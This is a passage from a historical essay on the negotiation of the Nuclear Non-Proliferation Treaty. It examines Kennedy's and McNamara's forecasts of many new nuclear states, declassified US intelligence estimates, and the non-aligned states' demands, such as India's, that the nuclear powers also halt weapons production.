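# What the Negotiators of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Said Would Happen Without It

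## The treaty and the question of what to compare it with

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. It opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Five members may keep the nuclear weapons they have, and all the others promise not to make or acquire any. Diplomats were arguing about that arrangement before there was a text, and much of the argument depended on what they thought would happen without a treaty.

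### What the members promise

Article IX of the official text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France (which first tested in February 1960) and China (October 1964). No other state had tested a weapon by the time the treaty opened for signature. Because the cutoff date is fixed, no state that tested later can qualify. India exploded a device in 1974, but under the treaty it is still a non-nuclear-weapon state and could join only by promising not to have nuclear weapons.

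Articles I and II contain the main obligations, which a declassified American paper in the National Security Archive describes as "at the core" of the draft. The nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or get them. The non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, they also accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

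In return, Article IV confirms every member's right to civil nuclear energy and commits members that are able to share the technology to do so. Article V promises the non-nuclear members cheap access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Article VI commits every member, nuclear or not, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

Critics call the treaty unequal, and on the text alone it is hard to disagree. Only the non-nuclear members give up making weapons, and only they have to let inspectors in. The five nuclear-weapon states may go on building and improving their arsenals. They may also help one another do so, since Article I's ban on assistance covers only help to non-nuclear states. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block it. In return,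 Article VI obliges the five to negotiate, but it sets no deadline for results. Both classes have the same right to withdraw. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

### From the Irish Resolution to entry into force

Ireland raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations as an issue separate from general disarmament. Shaker (1980), who had served in the Egyptian delegation at the later talks, traces this effort through UN records in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. In 1958 Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, told a General Assembly committee that the danger would grow in geometric progression as the number of nuclear states rose. The great powers had much to lose in a nuclear war, he argued, while a small state or a revolutionary group had less to lose and its war could easily draw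 the great powers in. Aiken also feared that weapons would spread during the slow talks on general disarmament and wreck the talks.

He also argued that as long as the nuclear powers were free to give weapons to their allies, every other state had to consider that a rival might get one, and might start building its own as a precaution. A promise by the nuclear powers not to transfer weapons, he said, would remove that motive.

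It took Aiken four sessions to get his resolution. In 1958 he withdrew his draft after its paragraph about the danger won 37 votes, with 44 abstentions. The Soviet Union abstained on the 1959 Irish text, and the United States abstained on the 1960 one. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted what diplomats have since called the Irish Resolution. It asked all states to work for an agreement in which the nuclear states would not give up control of nuclear weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and the other states would not make nuclear weapons or acquire control of them.

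The United States voted for the resolution because of the word "control." *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified State Department history, says Washington took the word to permit American weapons on allied soil and even a jointly manned NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force. The Soviet government, worried about West Germany, insisted that any agreement block that fleet. The resolution did not limit what the nuclear states could build for themselves. Shaker argues that it did not thereby endorse their arms race, because the whole idea rested on the assumption that they would disarm in the foreseeable future.

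The talks then moved to Geneva, to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, whose verbatim records carry the symbol ENDC/PV. The United States, Britain, Canada, France and Italy had seats for NATO, and the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania had seats for the Warsaw Pact. The other eight members belonged to neither alliance: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on these eight after four months of bargaining, and Shaker suggests that some got their seats partly because they looked like potential nuclear powers. The American and Soviet delegates were permanent co-chairmen, and the Committee had no provision for votes.

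France never took its seat on the Committee. According to the U.S. Department of State history, President de Gaulle thought the Committee was a propaganda exercise and wanted direct talks among the five nuclear powers. Communist China was not a member of the Committee or the United Nations. So two of the five states whose arsenals the treaty accepts took no part in writing it.

The main dates are these:

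- 4 December 1961: the General Assembly adopts the Irish Resolution.
- 14 March 1962: the Eighteen-Nation Committee opens in Geneva.
- 17 August 1965: the United States presents its first draft treaty. The Soviet Union follows with its own on 24 September; the two clash over nuclear sharing within NATO.
- 19 November 1965: the Assembly adopts Resolution 2028, which sets five principles for the treaty, among them a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states.
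- 24 August 1967: the two powers submit separate but identical drafts, with the article on inspection still blank.
- 18 January 1968: they submit complete identical drafts, and on 11 March a joint one.
- June 1968: the Assembly approves the treaty.
- 1 July 1968: the treaty opens for signature.
- 5 March 1970: the treaty enters into force, for an initial term of twenty-five years.
- 11 May 1995: the members extend it indefinitely.

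The vote of June 1968 was 95 in favour and 4 against, with 21 abstentions. The roll-call that the IAEA printed shows Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia against. France abstained, as did Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight non-aligned states that had taken part in the negotiations. A vote in favour did not commit a state to join. Israel and Pakistan voted in favour, and neither has ever become a member.

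### Better than what?

Anyone who says that the treaty made the world safer, or that it cheated the states without nuclear weapons, is comparing it with an alternative that never happened. This alternative is called a counterfactual, or baseline. Because nobody can observe it, two people who agree about every event since 1968 can still disagree about the treaty. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. If thirty would have had them without the treaty, it is one of the great successes of diplomacy, but if only ten would have, it has done little except give legal status to the weapons that five states already had.

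Even the treaty's defenders did not agree on what to compare it with. Aiken compared it with nuclear anarchy, in which one state after another would arm. For most of the negotiation, the Soviet government had a narrower fear. Shaker cites a study which found that, from November 1966 to April 1968, only slightly more than one per cent of Soviet public statements argued that the spread of weapons as such threatened uncontrollable nuclear war. Soviet delegates talked instead about West German access to NATO's nuclear weapons. For someone with that fear, a treaty that kept the bomb from West Germany would have been worth having even if it stopped nobody else. Premier Kosygin sounded like Aiken only at the signing, when he gave a speech, later reprinted by the IAEA, that praised the treaty as a barrier to further proliferation that made nuclear war less likely.

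Speakers in the 1960s also ran together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Forecasting what would probably happen without the treaty means estimating how many more states would build weapons and how much harm would follow if they did. Aiken's geometric progression is about the harm, and it more or less assumes the growth in numbers. To test that assumption, one has to look at which states could have built a bomb and which had reason to.

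*What else could governments have agreed on?* India's delegate said his country voted for the Irish text of 1960 because "it was the least we could obtain", and added that India still wanted the total abandonment of nuclear weapons. Whether India could have obtained more depends on what Washington and Moscow would have accepted, which information about Indian reactors cannot settle. Their positions also changed. In 1960 the American delegate argued that the nuclear powers could not expect others to go without nuclear weapons indefinitely while refusing to halt their own build-up. Shaker notes that the United States later abandoned this argument and pressed for a treaty that did not require the nuclear powers to halt their build-up.

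Argentina, which was not seeking a bomb, objected in 1958 that Aiken's proposal would give "legal sanction" to an unequal situation. Whether that objection is sound does not depend on whether the forecast is correct. Aiken answered in a 1961 article that a state which gives up nuclear weapons serves its own vital interests better than one which adds to the danger of destroying civilisation. This may well be true, but it shows that the bargain is prudent without settling whether it is fair.

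A speaker can easily move from one of these to another in a single sentence. Ismael Fahmy, the Egyptian delegate, told the Assembly's First Committee in October 1965 that a treaty must not grant the nuclear powers privileges at the expense of everyone else, because many states, perhaps most, would hesitate to join such a one-sided agreement. He began with a claim about justice and ended with a prediction. Nearly every state in the world has since joined, which counts against the prediction but doesn't affect the claim about justice.

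The baseline is also different for a single government than for the world. Without this treaty, the world may have had no treaty at all, but a government deciding in 1968 whether to sign could stay out while most others joined. That was far more comfortable than having no treaty, because its neighbours would be under inspection and it would not. A government could consistently think the treaty good for the world and still decline to sign.

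Four comparisons recur in the debate, and three had supporters among the negotiators: Aiken's warning, the non-aligned demand for a treaty that bound everyone, and the case for sharing weapons within alliances. The West German foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, held that his country could renounce nuclear weapons only once the Multilateral Force existed, according to the U.S. Department of State history. The United States did not drop its own plans for such sharing until the autumn of 1966. A 1958 American law already allowed it to help an ally with nuclear weapons if that ally had made substantial progress on its own, which in practice meant Britain.

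The idea that the spread of nuclear weapons would do little harm had no such backing. Shaker found that nobody at the United Nations questioned the danger during the four years of Irish proposals. The idea's best-known advocates are two strategists, the French general Pierre Gallois in the early 1960s and the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz from 1981.

| The treaty compared with | Who held the comparison | How the treaty then looks |
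|---|---|---|
| A world of many nuclear states | Ireland; the United States; the Soviet Union at the signing | A barrier worth its unfairness |
| A treaty that bound the nuclear powers too | The non-aligned eight, India and Sweden above all | Half of what it should have been |
| Weapons shared with allies, or allowed to some states | West Germany; the United States until 1966, and in its help to Britain | A cost to allies who might have had a share; to Moscow, which feared that share, a gain |
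| A spread that does little harm | Gallois; Waltz | A cure for a danger that hardly exists |

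## The forecast of fifteen to twenty-five nuclear states

Aiken warned of a geometric progression but gave no figures. President John F. Kennedy gave figures at a news conference on 21 March 1963, and writers on the subject still quote them. He made two forecasts that day, which are easy to confuse. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) quotes both. Kennedy first said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France), and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer he spoke of a world, some time in the 1970s, in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons", and called that "the greatest possible danger and hazard."

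Kennedy's famous figure of twenty-five was the top of a range, and he dated it only by decade. His forecast for specific years went no higher than twenty. The totals for those years included the four states that already had nuclear weapons, so he was talking about six new nuclear states by 1970 and eleven to sixteen by 1975.

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, which he believed would keep other countries from getting weapons, so the numbers describe what he feared would happen if diplomacy failed. The same comparison supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the alternative to five nuclear states is twenty-five, then governments that reject the treaty because it is unequal are together accepting twenty more arsenals, some of them probably in neighboring countries. The privileges of the five look tolerable by comparison. The strength of this argument depends on how the figure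 of twenty-five was reached.

### McNamara's memorandum

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's forecast to a secret memorandum of February 1963 from his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, on the spread of nuclear weapons with and without a test ban (one archive's copy is dated 12 February, another's 16 February). McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon afterwards, because the cost of acquiring weapons might fall to a half or even a fifth of what it was.

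Eight new nuclear states and the existing four would make twelve in 1973. For Kennedy's forecast of fifteen or twenty in 1975 to come true, another three to eight states would have to acquire nuclear weapons within two years, and the only reason Lavoy reports for expecting this is the fall in cost.

McNamara also drew up a table of nineteen countries, including France. For most of them he estimated how many years it would take to test a bomb, to build one that an aircraft could carry and to put one on a missile, and he rated how strongly each country wanted the bomb. He rated only France and China "high". Israel and Egypt got "moderate to high", though he put Egypt more than ten years from a test, and West Germany got "moderate". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, Brazil and Australia got "low". He gave no dates for East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland, because the Soviet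 Union would not let them build nuclear weapons.

Adding the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to the nineteen gives a total of twenty-two, which is within Kennedy's range, but only if nearly every country in the table builds a bomb, whatever its motive. The shorter list of eight also has problems. It includes Australia, although the table rates Australia's motive as low and gives no date, and South Africa, which is not in the table.

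McNamara thought heavy costs and international pressure made it unlikely that every country able to build nuclear weapons would do so within the decade (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

McNamara called a test ban a necessary but not sufficient condition for keeping the number of nuclear countries small. Burr and Montford take him to mean a comprehensive ban, one that covered underground explosions. The treaty that Washington, London and Moscow signed in August 1963 left underground testing legal. McNamara told the Senate that it would still slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because testing underground cost more and took longer. The U.S. government's Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee was less hopeful, and in April 1964 it judged that the extra cost was unlikely to deter a government from developing weapons.

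If McNamara was right in February that a full ban was necessary, that condition was still unmet after August. Anyone who had believed the forecast in March still had reason to believe it, and to look for another way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Counting the means, then judging the motive

American intelligence agencies had been working on the question since 1957. Burr's *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports* describes the first study, which the State Department's intelligence bureau finished that May. Its analysts examined ten countries: France, West Germany, Sweden, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Japan, China, India, Israel and Brazil. They assessed whether each could build nuclear weapons, how likely it was to do so, and what the effects would be. They judged that East Germany and Czechoslovakia had the technology but lacked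 Moscow's permission, and that Israel would acquire nuclear weapons if it got the chance. They thought France, West Germany and Sweden were likely to have nuclear weapons within ten years, but of these only France did.

The study contributed to the first National Intelligence Estimate on the spread of nuclear weapons, in June 1957. A National Intelligence Estimate gives the agreed view of the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, and those that disagree can add footnotes. More estimates followed in 1958, 1960, 1961, 1963, 1964 and 1966, and they all distinguish a country's ability to build nuclear weapons from its motive for building them in roughly the same way.

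The means to build nuclear weapons were the easier part of the forecast. In September 1961 the estimators graded fourteen countries on four kinds of resources, in a table printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61, September 21*. France had top marks in all four and Canada in three. Israel and the Netherlands had the same marks.

The table shows Israel and the Netherlands with equal resources, but it doesn't account for how much each country wanted the bomb. By 1961 the same estimators counted Israel among the countries that had already decided in favour of the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). They did not think that about the Netherlands, which, unlike Israel, had no enemies on its borders.

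The CIA's estimate of 28 June 1963, *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, is the most useful of the series for this purpose because it came three months after Kennedy's news conference and is now almost fully declassified. It named eight countries, besides France and the three larger nuclear powers, with the physical and financial resources to build nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them within ten years. Lavoy, writing while the names were still secret, guessed that these were the eight on McNamara's list, but the estimate named Canada and Italy where McNamara had named Australia and South Africa.

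The table below sets the analysts' timing and judgement beside McNamara's rating of each country's motive.

| Country | Years from a decision to a first test | McNamara's rating of motive, February 1963 | The analysts' judgement, June 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Programme under way; test possible in 1964 | High | Already building weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Will probably try within several years unless outsiders deter it |
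| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Uncertain |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Peaceful work only for the next few years |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Probably not, even after a Chinese test |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Unlikely within ten years |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Highly unlikely |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Unlikely |

The analysts judged each country's motives by its politics. Every Canadian party opposed a national bomb. Sweden's Social Democratic government had repeatedly said it was about to decide whether to build one, then put the decision off. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory. It also had no good uranium deposits, nowhere to test and no plant for separating plutonium. Yet it had spent about $385 million on nuclear programmes between 1956 and 1962, more than any country outside the four nuclear powers.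 The analysts saw no sign of a weapons plan in this, but said they lacked the information to be confident about the future.

The judgements in this part of the work were shaky and could change quickly. In June 1963 the analysts expected Israel to try to acquire a nuclear weapon, but in December 1964 the CIA wrote that Israel had probably decided against it. The historian Avner Cohen, whom the National Security Archive cites, found that Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967.

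### How one new nuclear state could lead to many

The argument that many new nuclear states would soon emerge depends on a chain of causes, each supported by some evidence from the time.

The CIA analysts estimated that a minimal programme, producing one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion and $20 million to $30 million a year afterwards. About half of the initial sum was for research facilities, and the rest was for producing plutonium and for designing and making the bomb. A country could deliver such a weapon with bombers it already had or with converted airliners. Uranium, once scarce, was now fairly easy to buy, and enough information had spread for new programmes to avoid expensive mistakes.

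A programme large enough for a serious force, making fifteen to thirty bombs a year, would cost $600 million to $700 million before the first test. France had spent about $2.5 billion on its nuclear programme by the end of 1962, at least two-thirds of it connected with weapons, and the analysts expected its nuclear force to absorb 40 to 60 per cent of the French defence budget by the end of the decade. They thought such costs would put off most European states, which had no use for a token bomb against the Soviet Union. Low cost therefore mattered most for states with weak enemies nearby, such as Israel, which had more limited aims and could be content with a small number of bombs.

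Civil reactors could supply the material for a bomb. A reactor running on natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium, which a chemical plant can then separate out. By 1963, more than a hundred reactors were working or under construction in non-nuclear states, most of them small research models. The analysts noted that the early stages of a plutonium programme looked almost exactly like peaceful work.

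India shows how this could happen. It had a 40-megawatt reactor, built with Canada, that could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. The reactor was under inspection because it ran on heavy water from the United States. But India was about to produce enough heavy water of its own, and would soon have uranium that was also exempt from inspection. It could be free of outside controls in about two years and have a device two or three years after that. India could do all this without having announced a weapons programme, or even decided on one.

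Some reactors were less useful than others for making weapons. Two of the three large power reactors that Italy was building could run only on enriched fuel, which suppliers sold under inspection. But the number of reactors was growing, and the State Department's *Draft Position Paper*, written in 1964 before China's first test, warned that large power reactors around the world would soon be producing thousands of kilograms of plutonium a year.

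Cheap technology and plutonium give a government the option of building weapons, and a rival that has already built them gives it a reason to. The CIA analysts thought a Chinese bomb would strengthen the Indians who argued that their country must have its own or bend to Chinese pressure. They thought an Israeli bomb would drive Egypt, which could not build one alone within ten years, to look for technicians and equipment abroad, and that the Arab states would turn to Washington and Moscow for help. By 1965 State Department analysts had added that if India built weapons, Pakistan would probably want them too, and would probably ask China. The estimate of January 1966 has a passage on the "Snowball Effect".

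Allies could set one another off as well. An early American analysis, now in the National Security Archive, found that a West German move towards the bomb would put decisive pressure on France to build one. (France, as it turned out, did not wait.)

Military rivalry should spread nuclear weapons only so far, since Pakistan's bomb, for example, would not threaten Sweden. The State Department's officials connected one region with another mainly through prestige, which has no such geographical limit. If India, Israel, Japan or Sweden acquired its own weapons, they wrote, West Germany would probably feel that it had accepted second-class status by settling for a share in a NATO fleet. West Germany had no quarrel with any of the four, but it would have been a large industrial country that had agreed to go without its own weapons while smaller or poorer ones had not.

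Supporters of a treaty expected the spread of nuclear weapons to lead to accidents and to the escalation of local crises. The safety devices on American weapons were expensive, and CIA analysts thought new nuclear states would be tempted to do without them. An accidental explosion could cause panic, and if a stray missile landed on American or Soviet territory, there was "some slight chance" of an immediate nuclear exchange. The United States and the Soviet Union already tended to get involved in local crises, and they might do so more readily if one side had nuclear weapons.

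The analysts expected the great powers to react cautiously to an accident, and they thought nuclear weapons would make regional enemies more careful as well as more dangerous. Even if one side in a local war used a nuclear weapon, they did not think the United States and the Soviet Union would have to turn the conflict into an East–West confrontation. But they wrote that a local war with nuclear weapons present would be potentially more dangerous than one without them, if only because the weapons would add to the uncertainty.

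Together, these links support a claim that is weaker than Kennedy's numbers but harder to dismiss. The analysts wrote that, apart from China and Israel, only time and "self-imposed restraints" kept the eight countries from some kind of nuclear capability. Through peaceful programmes, several of them were approaching the point where they could build weapons quickly. If they abandoned their restraint, the number of nuclear states could rise fast. They might do so together, since one country's decision to build weapons weakened the restraint on others. On this view, a treaty is valuable even if no single country is likely to build a bomb, because it strengthens the restraint on all of them at once.

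### From "could" to "would"

McNamara's figures for the years to a first test in Canada, Sweden, Israel, West Germany, India, Italy and Japan are the same as those the CIA analysts used four months later. The analysts labelled theirs as years "after decision", but the heading in McNamara's table, as Lavoy reproduces it, gives only the number of years before a first test. The table therefore seems to put Canada a year or two from the bomb. Under the analysts' label, that period would begin only once Canada decided to build one, against the policy of all its political parties.

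Kennedy was careful to say "may" and to speak of a possibility, but he left out the column on motive, so his listeners could not tell how many of the twenty-five states wanted nuclear weapons. Later retellings also omit the "may". Gard contrasts today's nine nuclear states with the twenty-five that Kennedy "feared would possess" weapons as early as the 1970s, which presents the top of a range of possibilities as the forecast.

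In the State Department's internal 1964 paper, officials also wrote that unless the United States solved the problem in time, it would soon face a world of ten and then possibly twenty nuclear states. They listed only five countries besides China that had the technical ability to build weapons at that point: Israel, India, Sweden, Japan and West Germany. Adding China and all five of these to the four existing nuclear states makes ten. Reaching twenty would take ten more countries that could not yet build a bomb.

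State Department officials used the forecast to argue against waiting. They said the deadline was the day a government decided to build a weapon, not the estimated date of its first test, because the decision would be hard to reverse even if the test was years off. Three or four governments could make that decision at any time. The officials concluded that Washington should stop insisting that China join an agreement, because China would refuse and the talks would go nowhere. A world of five nuclear powers, they wrote, would be far better than one of ten or twenty. They also wanted to offer assurances Moscow could accept about the NATO fleet, before developments elsewhere made the Germans dissatisfied with the fleet. In January 1965 a committee appointed by President Johnson and chaired by Roswell Gilpatric likewise warned that the world was approaching a point of no return.

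William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was pressing for an agreement before any of these numbers were public. His letter to McNamara of 26 September 1962 is attached to Conger (1962), *Memorandum from Conger to Brubeck, September 27*. Foster wanted the Defense Department's support for a declaration against transferring nuclear weapons, and he asked for comments within a week. The letter contains no forecast. Foster argued that the agreement would require no sacrifice from the Pentagon, because it would leave room for a NATO nuclear force and, as far as he knew, would not block any transfer the Pentagon had planned. He also thought it would need no special inspection, since the Soviet Union had its own reasons not to spread the bomb.

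So one could think action was urgent without believing there would be twenty-five nuclear states. Foster's argument assumes only that some further spread is bad and that stopping it requires little sacrifice. It is a good argument for a promise by the nuclear powers not to hand over weapons. It is a much weaker argument for the treaty of 1968, which called for all the other states to give up making weapons and accept inspection, because those sacrifices had to be justified.

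### Doubts at the time

Some readers of the early estimates thought them too alarming. In 1958 the estimators said that Sweden was likely to build a bomb unless the world made progress on disarmament. The economics counsellor at the American embassy in Stockholm replied that they had exaggerated Sweden's potential, but the army attaché there largely agreed with the estimate. The memorandum sent back to Washington partly supported the counsellor, objecting to the "flat statement" about a Swedish bomb.

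The estimators themselves grew more cautious. In 1957 they were almost certain that a growing number of countries would get nuclear weapons over the next ten years, and they gave Japan an even chance of doing so. A year later they dropped the general prediction and assessed each country separately. In June 1963, soon after Kennedy's warning, they wrote that they expected more countries to follow Sweden and India to the threshold of a weapon and stop there, at least for a time, but did not expect "widespread proliferation" in the next ten years.

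China's first test, in October 1964, was the shock anticipated in the argument about rivals, and the estimators revised their view within days. They now thought India more likely than not to decide to build weapons within a few years. But according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, they still thought Japan would probably not decide to do so and that West Germany was unlikely to. By January 1966 their estimate included a snowball effect as a possibility, but India was the only country they considered likely to start a weapons programme in the next several years. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa might want weapons within ten years, but could not get them without substantial outside help.

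They also doubted that more nuclear states would change very much. In 1957 they had written that new nuclear powers were unlikely to make general war materially more probable. In 1958 they reversed that, saying that the spread of weapons would in most cases increase the chances of general war by widening local conflicts. Their 1963 view fell between the two. They judged that over ten years the spread would almost certainly not upset the balance between the great powers, and that China would not take significantly greater military risks once it had a bomb. But they thought China would probably become more assertive in tone, because it would expect the United States to hesitate before intervening in Asia. The State Department's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that the evidence for this was too thin and that it fit poorly with the preceding paragraph.

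In February 1963 analysts at Foster's agency did not believe that a test ban would do much to hinder the spread of nuclear weapons, but they valued it because it would improve the chances of other measures. In June the CIA's estimators considered a direct agreement against the spread. They predicted that China would refuse to sign and doubted that France or Israel would join. Those were three of the four countries with the strongest motives in McNamara's table. But the estimators also thought that the existence of an agreement alone would inhibit other states that stayed outside it, and would help opponents of the bomb in countries that had not yet decided whether to build one, such as Sweden. They expected pressure on the Swedish government to acquire the bomb to grow if other countries went on acquiring weapons and disarmament talks got nowhere.

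There were therefore two official baselines when negotiations for a treaty began. Kennedy's figure was fifteen or twenty nuclear states in 1975. The estimators expected the existing four, China, probably Israel, and perhaps one or two more by 1973, and they did not assume that there would be a treaty. By their forecast, a treaty that stopped further spread would have prevented very little in its first few years. But the forecast covered only ten years, while the treaty's initial term was to be twenty-five, and the estimators warned that peaceful programmes could lay the foundation for weapons programmes after those ten years.

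## The non-aligned demand that the nuclear powers be bound too

Kennedy and the estimators disagreed about how many states would build nuclear weapons without a treaty. The eight non-aligned delegations in Geneva wanted a more ambitious treaty, one that would also stop the five existing nuclear states from making more weapons. The usual proposal was a cut-off, an end to the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons. A cut-off would have left existing bombs in place but limited how many more the five could make.

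By that standard, the drafts that Washington and Moscow wrote were incomplete, because they aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries but did not limit existing arsenals. The Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, went further and argued that a treaty could not stop the spread without also limiting those arsenals.

### Resolution 2028

In the autumn of 1965 the General Assembly had an American draft treaty before it, and soon a Soviet one. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1965) attached the American text to its report. Under this draft, nuclear states would not pass weapons into the national control of others or help others to make them, and non-nuclear states would not make or acquire them. The hope of halting the arms race appeared only in the preamble, which was not binding. Unlike the final treaty, the draft had the same inspection clause for all parties, nuclear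 or not. Each would cooperate in facilitating international safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities.

Ismael Fahmy, the Egyptian delegate, thought the Assembly should agree on principles before anyone drafted further. According to Shaker, he put eleven points to the First Committee on 22 October, and the other seven non-aligned delegations asked him to turn them into a resolution. The United States objected that the Irish Resolution already supplied the principles and that a debate about new ones would only repeat known positions. The Soviet Union offered a resolution of its own, in which nuclear states would promise not to transfer weapons and the others not to acquire them. Neither power's text limited existing arsenals. After almost daily talks with the eight, both powers accepted the non-aligned version, which set these principles for the treaty:

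- (a) It should have no loopholes that might let "nuclear or non-nuclear Powers" proliferate nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly, in any form.
- (b) It should contain an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.
- (c) It should be a step towards general and complete disarmament and, more particularly, nuclear disarmament.
- (d) It should have acceptable and workable provisions to make it effective.
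- (e) It should not affect the right of states to make regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of their territories.

Mexico, which was working on such a regional treaty for Latin America, suggested the last one. Fahmy introduced the text on 8 November, and the First Committee adopted it the same day without discussion. The Assembly adopted it as Resolution 2028 on 19 November, by 93 votes to none, with Cuba, France, Guinea, Pakistan and Romania abstaining.

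The resolution passed so easily partly because each side could read it in its own way. The Soviet delegate took principle (a) as a ban on West German access to nuclear weapons. The American delegate said his country's draft treaty left no loopholes and so did not conflict with the principle. India took the words "nuclear or non-nuclear Powers" to mean that the nuclear states must stop making weapons too. Pakistan's delegate complained that the principles were so vague that they sounded like platitudes, and he wondered whether the sponsors had merely put off the difficult decisions.

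Delegates disagreed most about principle (b), the balance of obligations. The Congolese delegate thought the nuclear powers should stop making weapons and begin destroying the ones they had. India's foreign minister, Swaran Singh, had told the Assembly that the non-nuclear powers should renounce nuclear weapons and that, at the same time, the nuclear powers should stop producing them and agree to reduce their stocks. Pakistan called this reading of the principle a retrograde step. It wanted the spread of weapons dealt with first and separately, as a matter of the highest importance.

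### What the eight asked for together

In a joint memorandum of 15 September 1965, the eight had already written that measures against the spread of nuclear weapons should be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps to halt the arms race and to limit, reduce and eliminate nuclear stocks and the means of delivering them. Shaker, who joined the Egyptian delegation in that period, explains the phrase as a compromise. India and Sweden wanted these steps taken at the same time as the treaty. The rest hoped for that too, but were willing to let the steps follow.

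A second joint memorandum, on 19 August 1966, listed the tangible steps that one or another of the eight had proposed:

- a ban on all nuclear tests, including those underground;
- a complete cut-off;
- a freeze on stocks of weapons and delivery systems, and then their gradual reduction;
- a ban on using nuclear weapons;
- assurances of security for states without them.

The eight described the test ban and the cut-off as effective non-proliferation measures in themselves. Both would also bind a country seeking its first bomb, which would have to develop it without testing it or making the material for it. The eight also asked for periodic reviews of the treaty so that members could check whether the promises had been kept.

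But the memorandum left open how binding the steps had to be, since they could go into the treaty as provisions or as a declaration of intention. The United States had already put a declaration of intention into its preamble, so if a declaration was enough, it had met much of the demand before the eight made it. The eight never agreed on a minimum below which they would all refuse to sign.

The Assembly returned to the subject later in 1966 with Resolution 2153 A. In Trivedi's summary, the resolution gave the treaty three aims: to stop nuclear arsenals from growing, nuclear weapons from spreading over the world, and the number of nuclear powers from increasing. He thought the great powers were neglecting the first aim.

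### Trivedi's speech of 28 September 1967

The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967. Five weeks later Trivedi gave the fullest version of India's case, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967).

He began by arguing that further proliferation was only the consequence of past and present proliferation, and that nobody could deal effectively with the danger of new nuclear states while the existing ones went on producing weapons. He used "proliferation" for the making of nuclear weapons by any state, and "dissemination" for the transfer of weapons from one state to another. By these definitions, a treaty that let five states keep making weapons was not really a non-proliferation treaty.

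Trivedi then argued that the nuclear powers had once agreed with him. In 1946 the Soviet Union had answered the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, by calling for a ban on producing nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months. In the 1950s Jules Moch of France and Anthony Nutting of Britain told a UN disarmament subcommittee that additional countries could be kept from getting nuclear weapons only if the existing nuclear powers stopped producing them. The United States had also long treated a production cut-off as a first step. Britain and France had warned that other countries would otherwise build weapons, Trivedi said, and that was what happened in 1952, 1960 and 1964.

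Those are the years of the first British, French and Chinese tests, and they support his argument less well than he thought. Britain tested in 1952, more than three years before the March 1956 statement by Nutting that Trivedi cited. France, which Moch represented, tested in 1960. A government that says others will arm unless the great powers stop, and then arms itself, has revealed something about its own conditions for not arming, or at least its excuse for doing so. China might have built a bomb whatever the United States and the Soviet Union did with their reactors. The order of events does not show that a cut-off would have prevented any of the three tests.

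Trivedi's next argument is stronger. Other delegates had argued that since the cut-off had never led to a treaty, the Committee should try something else. Trivedi replied that it made no sense to discard a correct solution for an incorrect one just because nobody had signed it yet. Governments had not achieved general disarmament either, and they had not given it up. This is a good reply to the view that the failure to agree on a cut-off shows it was the wrong idea. But the Americans were worried about time, and one can share that worry while believing that a cut-off would be the better remedy if it were available.

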